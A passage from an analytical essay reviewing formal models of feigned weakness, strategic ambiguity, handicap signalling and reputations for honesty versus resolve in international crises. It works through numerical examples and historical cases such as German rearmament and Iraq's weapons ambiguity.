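Slantchev concludes that a rival can't safely take silence for weakness. In the example, a low demand is still evidence of weakness, because it lowers the rival's estimate of the probability that the state is strong from 40 to 25 per cent. But silence is least informative when the rival finds it expensive to prepare. If arming cost the rival 0.12, the estimate would fall only to 35 per cent, and the rival would learn almost nothing from the low demand.

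In other models, strong states have different reasons to stay quiet. In one by Shuhei Kurizaki, which Slantchev discusses, a state can threaten its rival in public or in private. Conceding to a private threat is less humiliating, so the rival will concede even when it suspects a bluff. A strong state therefore does as well with a private threat as with a public one, though it gains nothing by looking weak.

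Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale, goes further in *Dynamic Screening*, a summary of his own article. He argues that the most resolved states don't try to prove their resolve, because they mind war least and gain least from a burdensome effort to avoid it. In his model, a continuing crisis strains both sides, and either can attack or concede at any moment. The most resolved states attack early and the least resolved concede early, so the states that negotiate longest are moderately resolved. A rival then reads long and burdensome diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. If Reich is right, a quiet state may be strong without intending to deceive anyone, and a government looking for deliberate deception could miss that strength.

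States may also be uninformed by choice. In *Essays on Information and Conflict*, a dissertation that Slantchev supervised, Lindsey (2016) finds that under broad conditions states often do not disclose information about themselves or gather it about their opponents. Slantchev's model leaves out spying, which a rival that distrusted silence would presumably try first.

### False optimism

Wars are easier to start when both sides expect to win. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs 2020) explains why such mutual optimism is hard to reconcile with rational behaviour. If a country attacks only when its private information is favourable, its willingness to attack should make the enemy less confident. Yet when Russia ordered general mobilisation in 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated.

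In Slantchev's second model, the two sides can hold incompatible expectations even though each reasons correctly from the information it has. When the state and its rival are equally efficient and the rival thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state expects to win with probability two-thirds. The rival does too, because half the time it would meet a weak state that doesn't fight. The strong state could correct the rival's estimate but would be worse off if it did.

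He adds that the deception can mislead the state that practises it. If a strong state has encouraged its rival to feel confident and the rival starts taking risks, the strong state may ignore a warning. It would normally treat those risks as a sign that the rival was stronger than it had thought, but it instead attributes them to its own deception, so neither side learns anything before they fight.

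This danger is plausible, but it goes beyond the published model, in which the rival has no secrets for its confidence to reveal. It matters only if the rival also knows something the state doesn't. The state would then be wrong to assume that its deception caused all of the rival's confidence, and a careful state would attribute only part of that confidence to the deception.

### Secret allies

Defensive alliances are meant to deter, but they can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about them. Slantchev suggests that feigned weakness explains why states sometimes keep alliances secret anyway. An enemy that learns of an alliance may arm or find allies of its own, which could cancel the benefit. A state that keeps its alliance secret gets worse terms in negotiations, but if war comes, its enemy won't have prepared to fight two opponents.

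The explanation fits the model well, since a state with a secret ally is a strong state that looks weak. It assumes that the enemy could respond in time if it knew of the alliance, and that the ally will keep both the secret and the promise. The ally is less likely to keep the promise than the secret, because a government that breaks a secret promise disappoints its partner but avoids public embarrassment.

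*Secrecy among Friends* offers a rival explanation in which secret pacts are connected, so that an ally that has made one secret alliance tends to keep its later ones secret too. If so, many alliances are secret because of earlier agreements, and their secrecy has little to do with surprising an enemy. Both explanations could be right, with surprise accounting for the first pact and habit or consistency for the rest. Researchers could test this by checking whether secrecy is more common when the enemy could have responded to the news. If it is equally common when the enemy could have done nothing, surprise is a poor explanation.

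### Do open democracies bargain worse?

Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage in crises, but Slantchev argues that their openness may hurt them. If a rival believes a threat, it may start preparing for war, and a leader whose domestic debates reveal the country's resolve can't feign weakness.

He compares the feint equilibrium with a separating one, in which strong states never hide their strength. He thinks that openness pushes democracies towards the separating equilibrium. He concludes that a weak democracy gets worse terms than a weak autocracy, because the rival knows that a democracy making a low demand is not secretly strong. He also concludes that a strong democracy has to run a higher risk of war than a strong autocracy to get the same terms.

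The claim about weak democracies holds in the example. When war is costly, a weak state gets 0.525 if strong states sometimes feign weakness, and only 0.40 if they never do. The claim about strong democracies is less well supported. Slantchev reaches it by assuming that a strong state is indifferent between the two demands in both equilibria, but a separating equilibrium does not require this indifference, and the example rules it out. A strong state would get 0.40 from the low demand and 0.45 from war with a prepared rival, so it would make the high demand even if the rival were certain to refuse.

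A more basic objection is that an open state may do at least as well as a secretive one. The rival refuses high demands to stop weak states from making them. If newspapers and parliamentary debates show the rival which kind of state it faces, a weak democracy can't pass for a strong one, and the rival has no reason to refuse. A strong democracy would then get 0.75 without a war. With a 40 per cent chance of being strong, an open state would average 0.54, slightly more than the 0.525 that a secretive state gets. When the costs of war are low, both average about 0.46. The open state would avoid war in both cases, whereas the secretive one would fight in 15 or 42 crises out of 100.

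Slantchev is probably right that openness hurts a democracy with little will to fight, but probably wrong that it hurts a resolved one. Whether openness hurts depends on how much outsiders can learn from domestic politics. Noisy public arguments can mislead a rival as easily as inform it, and a democracy can keep a weapon secret even if it can't hide the public mood. Slantchev notes that armies are easier to observe than the will to use them.

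### Giving up strength in order to be believed

In Slantchev's model, hiding strength pays because revealing it provokes a response that hurts the strong state. But an unwelcome response can also make a state's words more credible. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, starts from the danger that a threat will cause a breach in relations beyond the issue in dispute. That danger can discourage less resolved states from bluffing, which gives the rival reason to take a threat seriously. Whether strong states speak or hide depends on whether the response would hurt them less than it would hurt weak states.

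Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, builds a theory on cases where weak states have more to lose. He borrows from biology the idea of a handicap, a signal of strength that consists of giving some strength up. A state handicaps itself by reducing its ability to fight or holding some of it back. In his model, a state that knows its own strength makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and chooses the size of its handicap at the same time. Stronger states choose larger handicaps, and larger handicaps are more likely to make the rival back down. The rival still fights some of the time, and the risk of fighting while handicapped deters weaker states from copying the signal.

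A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a strong state wins with probability 0.80 and a weak one with 0.30, war costs each side 0.10, and the rival cannot arm. A strong state can then demand 0.90. To keep weak states from demanding the same, the rival has to refuse at least 71 per cent of the time. Now suppose the strong state gives up a weapon it barely needs but a weak state would depend on. That lowers its chance of winning to 0.78, but would lower a weak state's to 0.10. The strong state can still demand 0.88, and the rival needs to refuse only 55 per cent of the time, because a weak state now risks more by imitating the strong one. The strong state ends up slightly better off, and wars are less frequent.

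Reich's main result is that a state can always reveal how strong it is if it can both bargain and handicap itself, but one method alone is not always enough. Bargaining alone fails for the strongest states. A rival would never want to fight them, so it can't credibly threaten to refuse their demands, and weaker states can safely make the same demands.

As Reich notes, Slantchev's model reverses the assumption behind handicaps. In the earlier example, facing a prepared rival lowers a strong state's chance of winning by 0.25 and a weak state's by only 0.05, so exposure is a bad way to prove strength. A handicap works when the weak state loses more than the strong one. The two theories therefore apply to different kinds of strength. A state that relies on a secret plan or a concealed army has good reason to hide it, while a state with enough reserves to waste some has good reason to show that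 it can.

Reich's main example is from the American Civil War. In July 1862, after a series of defeats near Richmond, President Lincoln told his cabinet that he meant to declare all slaves in Confederate-held territory free. Secretary of State William Seward warned that Britain and France, which were considering intervention on the Confederate side, would see the move as an act of desperation. Lincoln waited until after the Union victory at Antietam. Reich interprets the delay as a handicap, in which the Union tried to look confident of winning by holding back a measure that would have caused unrest among its enemies.

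The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Union could not yet enforce emancipation in the territory concerned, so it may have lost little by delaying the Proclamation, and a weaker government could have waited too. Waiting also did not convince everyone. British newspapers mocked the Proclamation as "Lincoln's last card", and the foreign secretary, Russell, and the chancellor of the exchequer, Gladstone, renewed their calls for action. Reich takes this reaction as a sign that Seward had been right about how the measure would look. But by Reich's own account, it was Antietam that pushed Britain away from intervention, and a battlefield victory is hard for a weak state to fake.

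## The case for hiding strength so as not to provoke a rival

In Slantchev's account of surprise, a strong state hides its power so that it will do better if talks fail. But a state may also hide its power to avoid a fight, because it fears that a rival who saw its strength growing would arm, find new allies or attack before the buildup was complete.

While a state is hiding its strength, it is hard to tell whether it plans a surprise attack or fears a strike. Once it is ready, a state that plans a surprise should keep hiding until it attacks, while a state that feared a strike has reason to announce that a strike would now be too dangerous. North Korea fits the second pattern. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) quotes a North Korean vice-minister who warned visiting American scientists that if they reported that his country had nuclear weapons, the United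 States might act against it. North Korea declared in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and tested one the next year. The vice-minister was talking to Americans, so his explanation may have been a bargaining move.

### When a rival would strike

Suppose a state is building a new weapon. A rival expects to lose 0.4 of the disputed good if the programme succeeds, but it can destroy the programme now and lose only 0.1. It strikes if it thinks the programme has more than a 25 per cent chance of success, because its expected loss from waiting is then greater than 0.1. If the state could retaliate and raise the rival's loss from a strike to 0.5, the rival would never strike, since it would lose only 0.4 even if the programme were certain to succeed.

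| The programme | Cost of a strike to the rival | Rival strikes if it thinks success more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot yet retaliate | 0.1 | 25 per cent |
| Cannot yet retaliate, but a strike works only half the time | 0.1 | 50 per cent |
| Can retaliate a little | 0.3 | 75 per cent |
| Can retaliate in full | 0.5 | Never strikes |

A state benefits from hiding its strength while it is vulnerable and displaying it once it no longer is. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about weapons programmes with several steps. A state that has completed only some of the steps may invite an attack that nobody would launch once it had completed them all. They left this problem for later work.

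Hiding a weapons programme can keep a rival's suspicion from rising, but it does little to lower it. Suppose 20 in every 100 similar states have a secret programme. If all 100 stay silent, the rival puts the chance at 20 per cent for each, which is too low to justify a strike. If 30 in 100 had one, the rival would strike any state that stayed silent. The 70 innocent states would then want to invite inspectors in, and the other 30 would give themselves away by refusing. So hiding works best for a state already under little suspicion, or when innocent states have their own reasons to keep inspectors out.

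The state could also trade the programme away. The rival would concede up to 0.1 to be rid of it, because a strike would leave the rival 0.1 worse off. Suppose success is worth 0.4 to the state and a strike would leave the state 0.2 worse off. If the state has an even chance of finishing unseen, hiding is worth 0.1 on average, which equals the most the rival would concede. The state should therefore hide the programme if it has a better than even chance of finishing unseen, and otherwise trade it away. Such a deal requires the rival to believe the state's promise not to build. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that inspections help because they rule out the cheapest places for a secret programme, which makes cheating more expensive.

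### German rearmament, 1933–35

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, tanks and submarines. In the 1920s German officers evaded these limits by training pilots at a secret base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. On 3 February 1933, four days after he became chancellor, Hitler told senior commanders that the build-up of the armed forces would be the most dangerous time. According to notes taken by General Curt Liebmann, who was present, he added that if France had statesmen, it would attack rather than give Germany time. Hitler was applying the threshold argument from the position of a state still below the threshold.

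Two years later Germany changed course. On 10 March 1935 Hermann Göring told the *Daily Mail* that Germany had an air force. On 16 March Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, though the treaty allowed only ten. Later that month he falsely told the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, and his colleague Anthony Eden that the German air force had already caught up with Britain's. Many German aircraft were trainers.

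Germany was not yet safe from a French attack in March 1935, so it was too early to reveal its true strength. Exaggerating that strength could make up some of the shortfall. In the illustration, a rival that thinks a strike is equally likely to cost 0.5 or 0.1 expects a cost of 0.3, and it strikes only if it thinks success is more than 75 per cent likely. At Stresa in April, Britain, France and Italy condemned the German announcements but did nothing more. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent as large as the British one.

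Like Khrushchev's later boasts, this one led a rival to build up its forces, as the British government enlarged its plans for the Royal Air Force in May. The earlier secrecy may not have achieved much either. Britain and France knew in outline that Germany was rearming, and a British white paper had cited this as a reason for higher defence spending before Göring said anything. France therefore held back in 1933 and 1934 for reasons other than ignorance, such as the burden of acting alone. Secrecy may still have made it easier for both governments to put off a decision. The case is good evidence that Hitler feared a preventive attack, but much weaker evidence that concealment prevented one.

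### When a threat provokes its target

Revealing resolve, like revealing weapons, may provoke a reaction. In the model in Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a state first decides whether to threaten a target. Making the threat does not in itself leave the state worse off. The target then decides whether to go ahead with the disputed action and whether to prepare for war. Finally, either side can attack. In most earlier models, the target could only give in or stand firm.

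If the target's preparation makes no difference, a threat is cheap talk and has no effect. If it does, less resolved states may keep quiet, because a determined target might arm and then attack them. The target can therefore learn from a threat. In Trager's example, the target initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the state would fight. A threat raises this to 31 per cent, and silence reduces it to zero. The target backs down 66 per cent of the time after a threat and never after silence.

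These percentages show the direction of the effect better than its size, because the payoffs printed with them can't be right. With those payoffs, war against an unprepared target would be worth at most 0.35 to the state, less than the 0.4 it would get by letting the matter go. No state would fight, so the target would have nothing to learn.

Trager's second result is that highly resolved states sometimes keep quiet too. When a target is likely to resist, a threat mostly serves as a warning. The most resolved states then attack without warning, slightly less resolved ones make threats they would carry out, others bluff, and the least resolved stay silent and at peace. Silence therefore lowers the target's estimate of the chance that the state would fight only from 14 to 13 per cent. Trager calls some of the resulting wars diplomatically avoidable, because the target would have given in if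 the state had made a threat. When threats are informative, they can reduce the risk of war, from 14 to 4 per cent in the most favourable case he describes.

His example is Israel's silence before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Had Israel threatened to attack, Iraq would most likely have mobilised its air defences and gone on building. But the motive here was again surprise, since Israel hid its intentions in order to fight on better terms. In the formal model, the resolved states that keep quiet all intend to attack.

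Trager introduces the motive of avoiding provocation when he goes beyond the model to consider the damage a target can do without a war. The table lists his examples.

| Threat or demand | What the target did |
|---|---|
| Austria threatened Russia during the Crimean War | Russia worked with France and Sardinia to strip Austria of northern Italy |
| The United States threatened China in the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s | China put great resources into nuclear weapons, perhaps partly for this reason |
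| The United States demanded in November 1941 that Japan leave China | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor |

Suppose a state values the outcome at 0.6 if the target of its threat gives way, 0.4 if it lets the matter go, and 0.1 if the target turns hostile and finds a powerful ally. It should make the threat only if it thinks the chance of that last outcome is below 40 per cent. States sometimes accept the risk. In 1876 Russia asked whether Germany would stay neutral in a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied that it could not guarantee this. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, feared that even so mild an answer might drive Russia into an alliance with France. Russia knew that he had reason to fear this and believed the answer. Russia and France formed an alliance some 15 years later, after Russia's relations with Germany had worsened for many other reasons.

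Trager's cases of provocation show that governments had reason to fear making threats, but not how often that fear stopped them, because archives usually contain no record of the threats that cautious governments never made. Threats that led to hostile alliances are much easier to find.

### Neither confirming nor denying

A state can also refuse to say whether it is strong, instead of showing its strength or passing for weak. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a great power faces a small one that has no advanced weapons but can try to build them. Most small powers would keep such weapons for defence, but a few might share them with terrorists. Inspectors can find out whether a small power has weapons, but not whether it might share them. The small power decides whether to try to build weapons and then whether to admit inspectors. The great power then decides whether to attack.

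Great powers also differ in when they would attack a small power. Doves never would, hawks would whether or not it was armed, and opportunists would only if it was unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces.

The paper has no numerical example, but one can choose payoffs that meet its conditions. Suppose that 55 of every 100 great powers are doves, 40 are opportunists and 5 are hawks, that one small power in ten is dangerous, and that half of all attempts to build weapons succeed.

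| What the small power does | Great powers that attack, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Proves that it has no weapons | 45 |
| Proves that it has weapons, and looks dangerous for doing so | 50 |
| Refuses inspections | 30 |

If a small power proves it is unarmed, the opportunists attack. If it proves it is armed, only the 5 hawks attack, provided the great power takes it for an ordinary government. If the great power instead concludes that it is dangerous, the opportunists attack too, along with a few doves. When the small power refuses inspections, the great power puts the chance of weapons at about 39 per cent, which deters 15 of the 40 opportunists. A small power that would be seen as dangerous if armed therefore does better to refuse inspections than to prove its status, whether or not it has weapons.

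The argument works only if a state that confirms it is armed comes under suspicion of being dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström defend this assumption by arguing that a dangerous government would value the weapons more, gain more from keeping them in peace, and so be readier to use them as a deterrent. The great power must also fear such a government enough to prefer fighting it to tolerating it. Without that fear, armed states would always reveal their weapons, and silence would show that a state was unarmed. Even with it, the model has another equilibrium in which everyone expects armed states to show their weapons, so silence signals weakness and ambiguity fails.

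The great power can also benefit from ambiguity. If small powers expect full disclosure, all of them try to build weapons, because being visibly unarmed is so dangerous. In the example, an ordinary small power that can refuse inspections tries only three times in four. This counts against the usual view that inspections always make the world safer, but the result holds only when weapons are moderately expensive. If they are cheap, small powers build them anyway. If they are very expensive, small powers wouldn't build them even under full inspection, and the great power loses nothing by insisting on it.

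Ambiguity also has a drawback for the small power. In the example, 25 of the 40 opportunists attack a silent country even if it turns out to be armed. Proof of its weapons would have deterred them if that proof had not also made the country look dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, may get some deterrence from ambiguity without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

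### Iraq between inspectors and Iran

Ambiguity can also help a country that faces one adversary who would attack if the country were weak and another who would strike if it were becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models this situation. In the model, whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

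Iraq was in roughly this position after its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. United Nations inspectors were searching for its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, and economic sanctions would last until the inspectors were satisfied. Iraq also bordered Iran, which it had fought from 1980 to 1988. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 and soon closed the programmes. Because it had destroyed the weapons in secret, it could not easily prove that it had disarmed.

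Saddam Hussein later told his inner circle that the weapons were gone. Baliga and Sjöström cite a 2006 study by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, which found that he still refused to dispel outsiders' doubts because he expected his enemies to attack if they knew. In its 2004 report under Charles Duelfer, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, named Iran as the main reason for Saddam's interest in such weapons. It also found that he never resolved the contradiction between disarming to end sanctions and keeping a deterrent. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had feared Iran discovering Iraq's weakness more than the consequences of keeping inspectors out, though as a prisoner he had reason to make his past decisions sound calculated.

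Such a position can collapse if the American threshold for attack falls. Suppose Iran would attack if it put the chance of Iraqi weapons below 10 per cent, and the United States would strike if it put the chance above 25 per cent. Iraq is safe as long as both estimates stay between those figures. If the United States came to fear a loss of 1 instead of 0.4, it would strike above 10 per cent, and no level of doubt would keep Iraq safe from both countries. Something like this may have happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American leaders began to worry that terrorists might obtain such weapons. Iraq could have become much less safe without changing its policy.

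Yet Iraq's ambiguity was probably not all policy. The Belfer Center notes that Iraqi officials went on acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered them to co-operate fully in August 1995. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) adds that the leadership struggled to make its subordinates carry out its wishes. The leadership also had little to gain from candour, because further admissions and further denials both made an end to sanctions unlikely. On this account, the apparent bluff aimed at Iran was partly the behaviour of a frightened and disobedient bureaucracy.

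It is also uncertain whether clear proof of disarmament would have prevented the war. Another post on Duck of Minerva argues that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, in which case proof might have mattered a great deal. But *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) describes two schools of thought. One holds that the Bush administration acted for security, against Iraq's supposed weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, the ambiguity about Iraq's weapons was more a justification for the war than a motive.

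### The deterrent nobody knows about

The obvious objection to hiding strength is that a deterrent cannot work if rivals do not know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union secretly builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power avoids this problem only because others suspect it has weapons.

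The objection has little force while a programme is unfinished, because there is nothing to deter with. Once the weapon works, the objection matters and the threshold favours displaying it. But this assumes that the weapon will still work after the rival learns of it. A missile will, but a means of jamming the rival's missiles may not, because the rival can find the weakness and repair it. The rival is likely to doubt a mere claim to have such a weapon, and a demonstration would show it what to fix.

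Green and Long therefore advise governments to consider how hard a capability would be to replace and how easily the rival could counter it. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines very well but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union made its submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover part of the capability. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration instead published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about the incident. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways of listening in and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change of procedures.

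The advice is hard to follow because a government has to predict its rival's response before revealing anything. Secrecy inside the government makes this worse. Green and Long point out that very few American officials know about all the secret programmes, and those few are usually too busy to weigh them against each other. Holmes adds that a weapon kept wholly secret may disappoint in battle because its crews can't practise with it under realistic conditions.

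A state can also show what a weapon does while misleading its rival about how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft could evade radar, and apparently fed it false technical details. By 1988, the CIA had found no sign of a working Soviet countermeasure. The evidence for the deception is weaker than the evidence for the aircraft and comes partly from a man who helped carry it out.

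## The case for honesty: how fear of being disbelieved limits bluffing

A government that deceives a rival may later need that rival to believe it. Anne Sartori based a theory of diplomacy on this point in *The Might of the Pen* (2002). A state whose bluff fails has more trouble communicating in subsequent disputes, and so is less likely to get what it wants. Fearon had acknowledged that costless announcements might matter between states that interact often, and Sartori's model shows how they could. She concluded that states can communicate their resolve without audience costs, and that military strength is not the only source of credibility.

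Sartori developed the argument further in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), holding that diplomacy "works precisely because it is so valuable". A state would lose nothing by lying if being believed had no value.

### One dispute after another

In Sartori's model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. Each side knows how much the issue matters to itself but not how much it matters to the other. Both values are set anew in each dispute, so a state that cared little about the last issue may care a great deal about this one.

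The defender first declares whether it will fight. The challenger then decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender fights or gives way. If the defender threatened to fight and then gives way, everyone can see that it was bluffing. Challengers ignore its declarations in the next two disputes, then listen again.

In one of Sartori's examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.4. The issue can be worth anything from 0 to 1 to either side, with all values equally likely. A side's expected payoff from war is therefore half the issue's value to it, minus 0.4, and its payoff from giving way is 0. A defender with no reputation to protect fights only if the issue is worth more than 0.8 to it, which happens in one dispute in five.

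A defender that others still believe behaves differently:

- If the issue is worth less than 0.25 to it, it admits that it will not fight.
- If the issue is worth between 0.25 and 0.58, it threatens to fight but gives way if the challenger attacks.
- If the issue is worth more than 0.58, it threatens to fight and does.

These limits follow from two numbers. Challengers attack after 69 per cent of threats, so 31 per cent of threats work. A failed bluff lowers the defender's payoff by the equivalent of 0.11, because challengers will ignore its threats in two disputes. The table gives the average payoff of each course of action for a few values of the issue.

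| Value of the issue to the defender | Admit it will not fight | Threaten, then give way if attacked | Threaten, then fight if attacked | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.21 | Concede |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.01 | Bluff |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | Fight |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 | Fight |

States are most tempted to bluff over moderately important issues, which are worth risking their credibility for but not worth a war. If an issue is trivial, a successful bluff wins too little to justify that risk. If it is important enough, the state would rather fight than give way, so its threat is not a bluff.

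In the row for 0.7, war is worth −0.05, so a state with no reputation to protect would give way, but a state that has threatened to fight would lose 0.11 by giving way, so it fights. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, likewise found that players in a laboratory game became more eager to fight after making a threat, even though threats had no direct effect on payoffs.

Of every 100 defenders a challenger might face, 42 would fight. All 42 make threats, as do 33 bluffers, while the other 25 admit that they will give way. A threat therefore raises the challenger's estimate that the defender will fight from 42 to 56 per cent, and 44 per cent of threats are bluffs. At these odds, attacking is worthwhile for any challenger that values the issue at more than about 0.31, so 69 per cent of challengers attack. The other 31 per cent do not, whereas every challenger takes what it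 wants after an admission.

### Why nobody has to enforce the punishment

Many punishments in international politics also hurt the states that impose them. Trade sanctions hurt the imposing country's own exporters, so governments are tempted to leave sanctions to others or give up early. A government can punish a state by ignoring its words without making a sacrifice or co-ordinating with anyone else. If challengers expect a defender's threats to be uninformative, the defender has no reason to threaten only when it means to fight. Its threats then do become uninformative, and each challenger is right to ignore them.

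While challengers ignore what the defender says, it fights only over issues worth more than 0.8 to it. Challengers see a 20 per cent chance that it will fight, and 91 per cent of them attack. The defender gets about 0.05 on average from a dispute, compared with about 0.14 when it has a record of honesty.

That difference of 0.09 slightly overstates what a state loses in each later dispute after a failed bluff. A state that kept its good reputation might soon have lost it by bluffing again, so the loss is about 0.065. If the state is always the defender and gives each dispute nine-tenths of the weight of the one before, its losses over the next two disputes add up to 0.11.

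On these assumptions, if a state were ignored for only one dispute as punishment, the loss would be too small for its threats to carry information, however much it cared about the future. Even if it is ignored for two disputes, its threats can carry information only if it gives the next dispute at least two-thirds of the weight of the present one. The theory therefore fits settled governments with long-standing rivals better than regimes that expect to fall within a year.

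### Why credible talk can mean more war

In Sartori's example, war is more common when states can make themselves believed, not rarer as one might expect. The table shows the average outcomes per 100 disputes.

| Outcome | Defender has an honest record | Challengers ignore the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger does not attack | 23 | 9 |
| Defender gives up the issue | 48 | 73 |
| War | 29 | 18 |

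An honest record makes deterrence work more often, with challengers holding back 23 times instead of 9. But it also makes the defender fight over issues it would otherwise give up. Of the 29 wars, 14 are over issues worth more than 0.8 to the defender, compared with the 18 it would fight over such issues if challengers ignored what it said. The other 15 are over issues worth between 0.58 and 0.8, which the defender fights over only to protect its credibility.

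Sartori claims only that credible talk usually makes war more likely. The result depends on whether the extra wars outnumber those that threats prevent. If war reduced each side's payoff by only 0.1, the same model would give about 69 wars in 100 disputes whether or not challengers listened. A state that loses so little by fighting will fight over most issues anyway, so its reputation gives it little further reason to fight.

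This complicates Sartori's broader claim that a reputation for honesty helps states settle disputes by diplomacy rather than force. In the example, a credible defender settles more disputes in its favour by diplomacy, but more disputes also end in force. The challenger's average payoff falls from 0.37 against a defender it can ignore to 0.25 against a credible one, and the two sides' combined payoff falls slightly, from 0.43 to 0.40. So a reputation for honesty benefits the state that has it, but a world of such states isn't necessarily more peaceful or better off.

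### Giving way on small issues

A state that wants others to believe its threats over important issues has to resist making threats over unimportant ones, which Sartori compares to not crying wolf. She describes the result as a kind of trade over time, in which states concede more often when they care less and get their way more often when they care more.

In the example, an honest record loses the defender about 2 small successes in 100 disputes but gains it 4 large ones. About 25 of the disputes concern issues worth less than 0.25 to the defender. If nobody listened to it, it would keep about 2 of these because the challenger did not care enough to attack. With an honest record, it gives up all 25. About 20 disputes concern issues worth more than 0.8, and in these the honest defender deters the challenger 6 times, compared with twice for a defender nobody listens to.

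A state's threats are also informative because it sometimes admits that it will not fight. If every defender threatened every time, a challenger would learn nothing from a threat and would keep its original estimate of 42 per cent. Because 25 defenders admit that they will give way, the other 75 are more credible.

In Trager's two-issue model, a state similarly becomes more believable on one issue by giving up leverage on the other, but the concession and the gain belong to the same negotiation. In Sartori's model they may be years apart, and a government has to accept a loss now for the sake of a future dispute that its successor may have to handle. Giving way for this reason is probably hard to defend in public, because voters can see what the government conceded but not the credibility it saved.

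Another objection is that chance decides how much each issue is worth in the model, while a real challenger can choose what to demand. A challenger that knows the defender will give up anything worth less than 0.25 could split an issue worth 0.6 into three demands worth 0.2 each, and the defender would honestly concede all three. To prevent this, the defender would have to treat the first small demand as part of a larger one and say so, and then the issue would no longer be small.

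### A name for honesty or a name for resolve

The worry about small demands is a standard argument for the opposite policy, which is to fight over minor issues so that nobody doubts one's will to fight over major ones. The two policies protect different reputations. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, define a reputation for resolve as a reputation for not backing down in a certain class of disputes. They use the term "signaling reputation" for a reputation for doing what one says one will do, and they count Sartori's reputation for honesty as the same idea. A state can gain one while losing the other:

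| What the state does | Reputation for honesty | Reputation for resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Says it will not fight, and gives way | Survives | Suffers |
| Threatens to fight, and gives way | Suffers | Suffers |
| Threatens to fight, and fights | Survives | Improves |

The two theories give different advice only in the top row. Which is right depends largely on whether resolve is a lasting trait. Suppose half of all states are generally resolute and give way over small issues half the time, while the rest give way nine times in ten. A rival that sees a state give way should then lower its estimate that the state is resolute from 50 to 36 per cent, however candid the state was about it. This can't happen in Sartori's model, because the value each state places on the issue is new in every dispute, so a concession in one dispute reveals nothing about the state's resolve in the next.

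A reputation for resolve probably carries over between some disputes but not others. Dafoe and colleagues note that this depends partly on whether similar things determine a state's resolve in each dispute. A government that gives up a distant trading post because it has no use for it reveals little about how it would defend its capital. If it gives up the post because its public will not tolerate casualties, a rival learns something that applies to the capital too. Sartori's advice is safest when a state can show why the issue is unimportant to it.

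A reputation for honesty lets a state make more detailed commitments. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, most reputations concern crude patterns of behaviour, such as always fighting for one's colonies. If others believe what a state says, it can commit itself to something specific, such as treating an enemy better if it surrenders early, simply by saying so. It can make credible promises as well as threats. A reputation for resolve does little to make promises credible, since a state known only for never backing down has not shown that it will stop when its terms are met.

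Reputations for honesty and for resolve may be hard to separate in practice. Dafoe and colleagues describe codes of honour in which cowardice, dishonesty and disobedience all damage a person's overall standing. If governments judge one another in this way, a state that admits it is unwilling to fight could make its other statements less credible too. That would undermine Sartori's trade, in which a state admits weakness to protect its reputation for honesty.

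Evidence that governments look ahead to later disputes also does not show whether they are protecting a reputation for resolve or for honesty. Dafoe and colleagues report a study by Todd Sechser, who found that states are more likely to resist coercive threats when the challenger is nearby, militarily powerful or has a history of aggression. Sechser argues that states care more about their reputation for resolve when they expect to face the same challenger again. But if a state had said it would resist, standing firm would protect its reputation for honesty as well.

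Scholars have studied reputations for resolve more than reputations for honesty. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review article, criticises recent work for focusing on resolve and neglecting other important kinds of reputation. Some of the evidence for reputations for resolve may therefore be evidence for reputations for honesty that nobody has tried to separate out.

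### What the model leaves out

In Sartori's model, states communicate about their resolve. Both sides know the odds of victory, and the only secret is how much each cares about the issue. The model therefore doesn't directly cover exaggerated claims about military strength, such as Khrushchev's missile boasts. A defender also can't gain anything by understating its resolve, because the odds are fixed.

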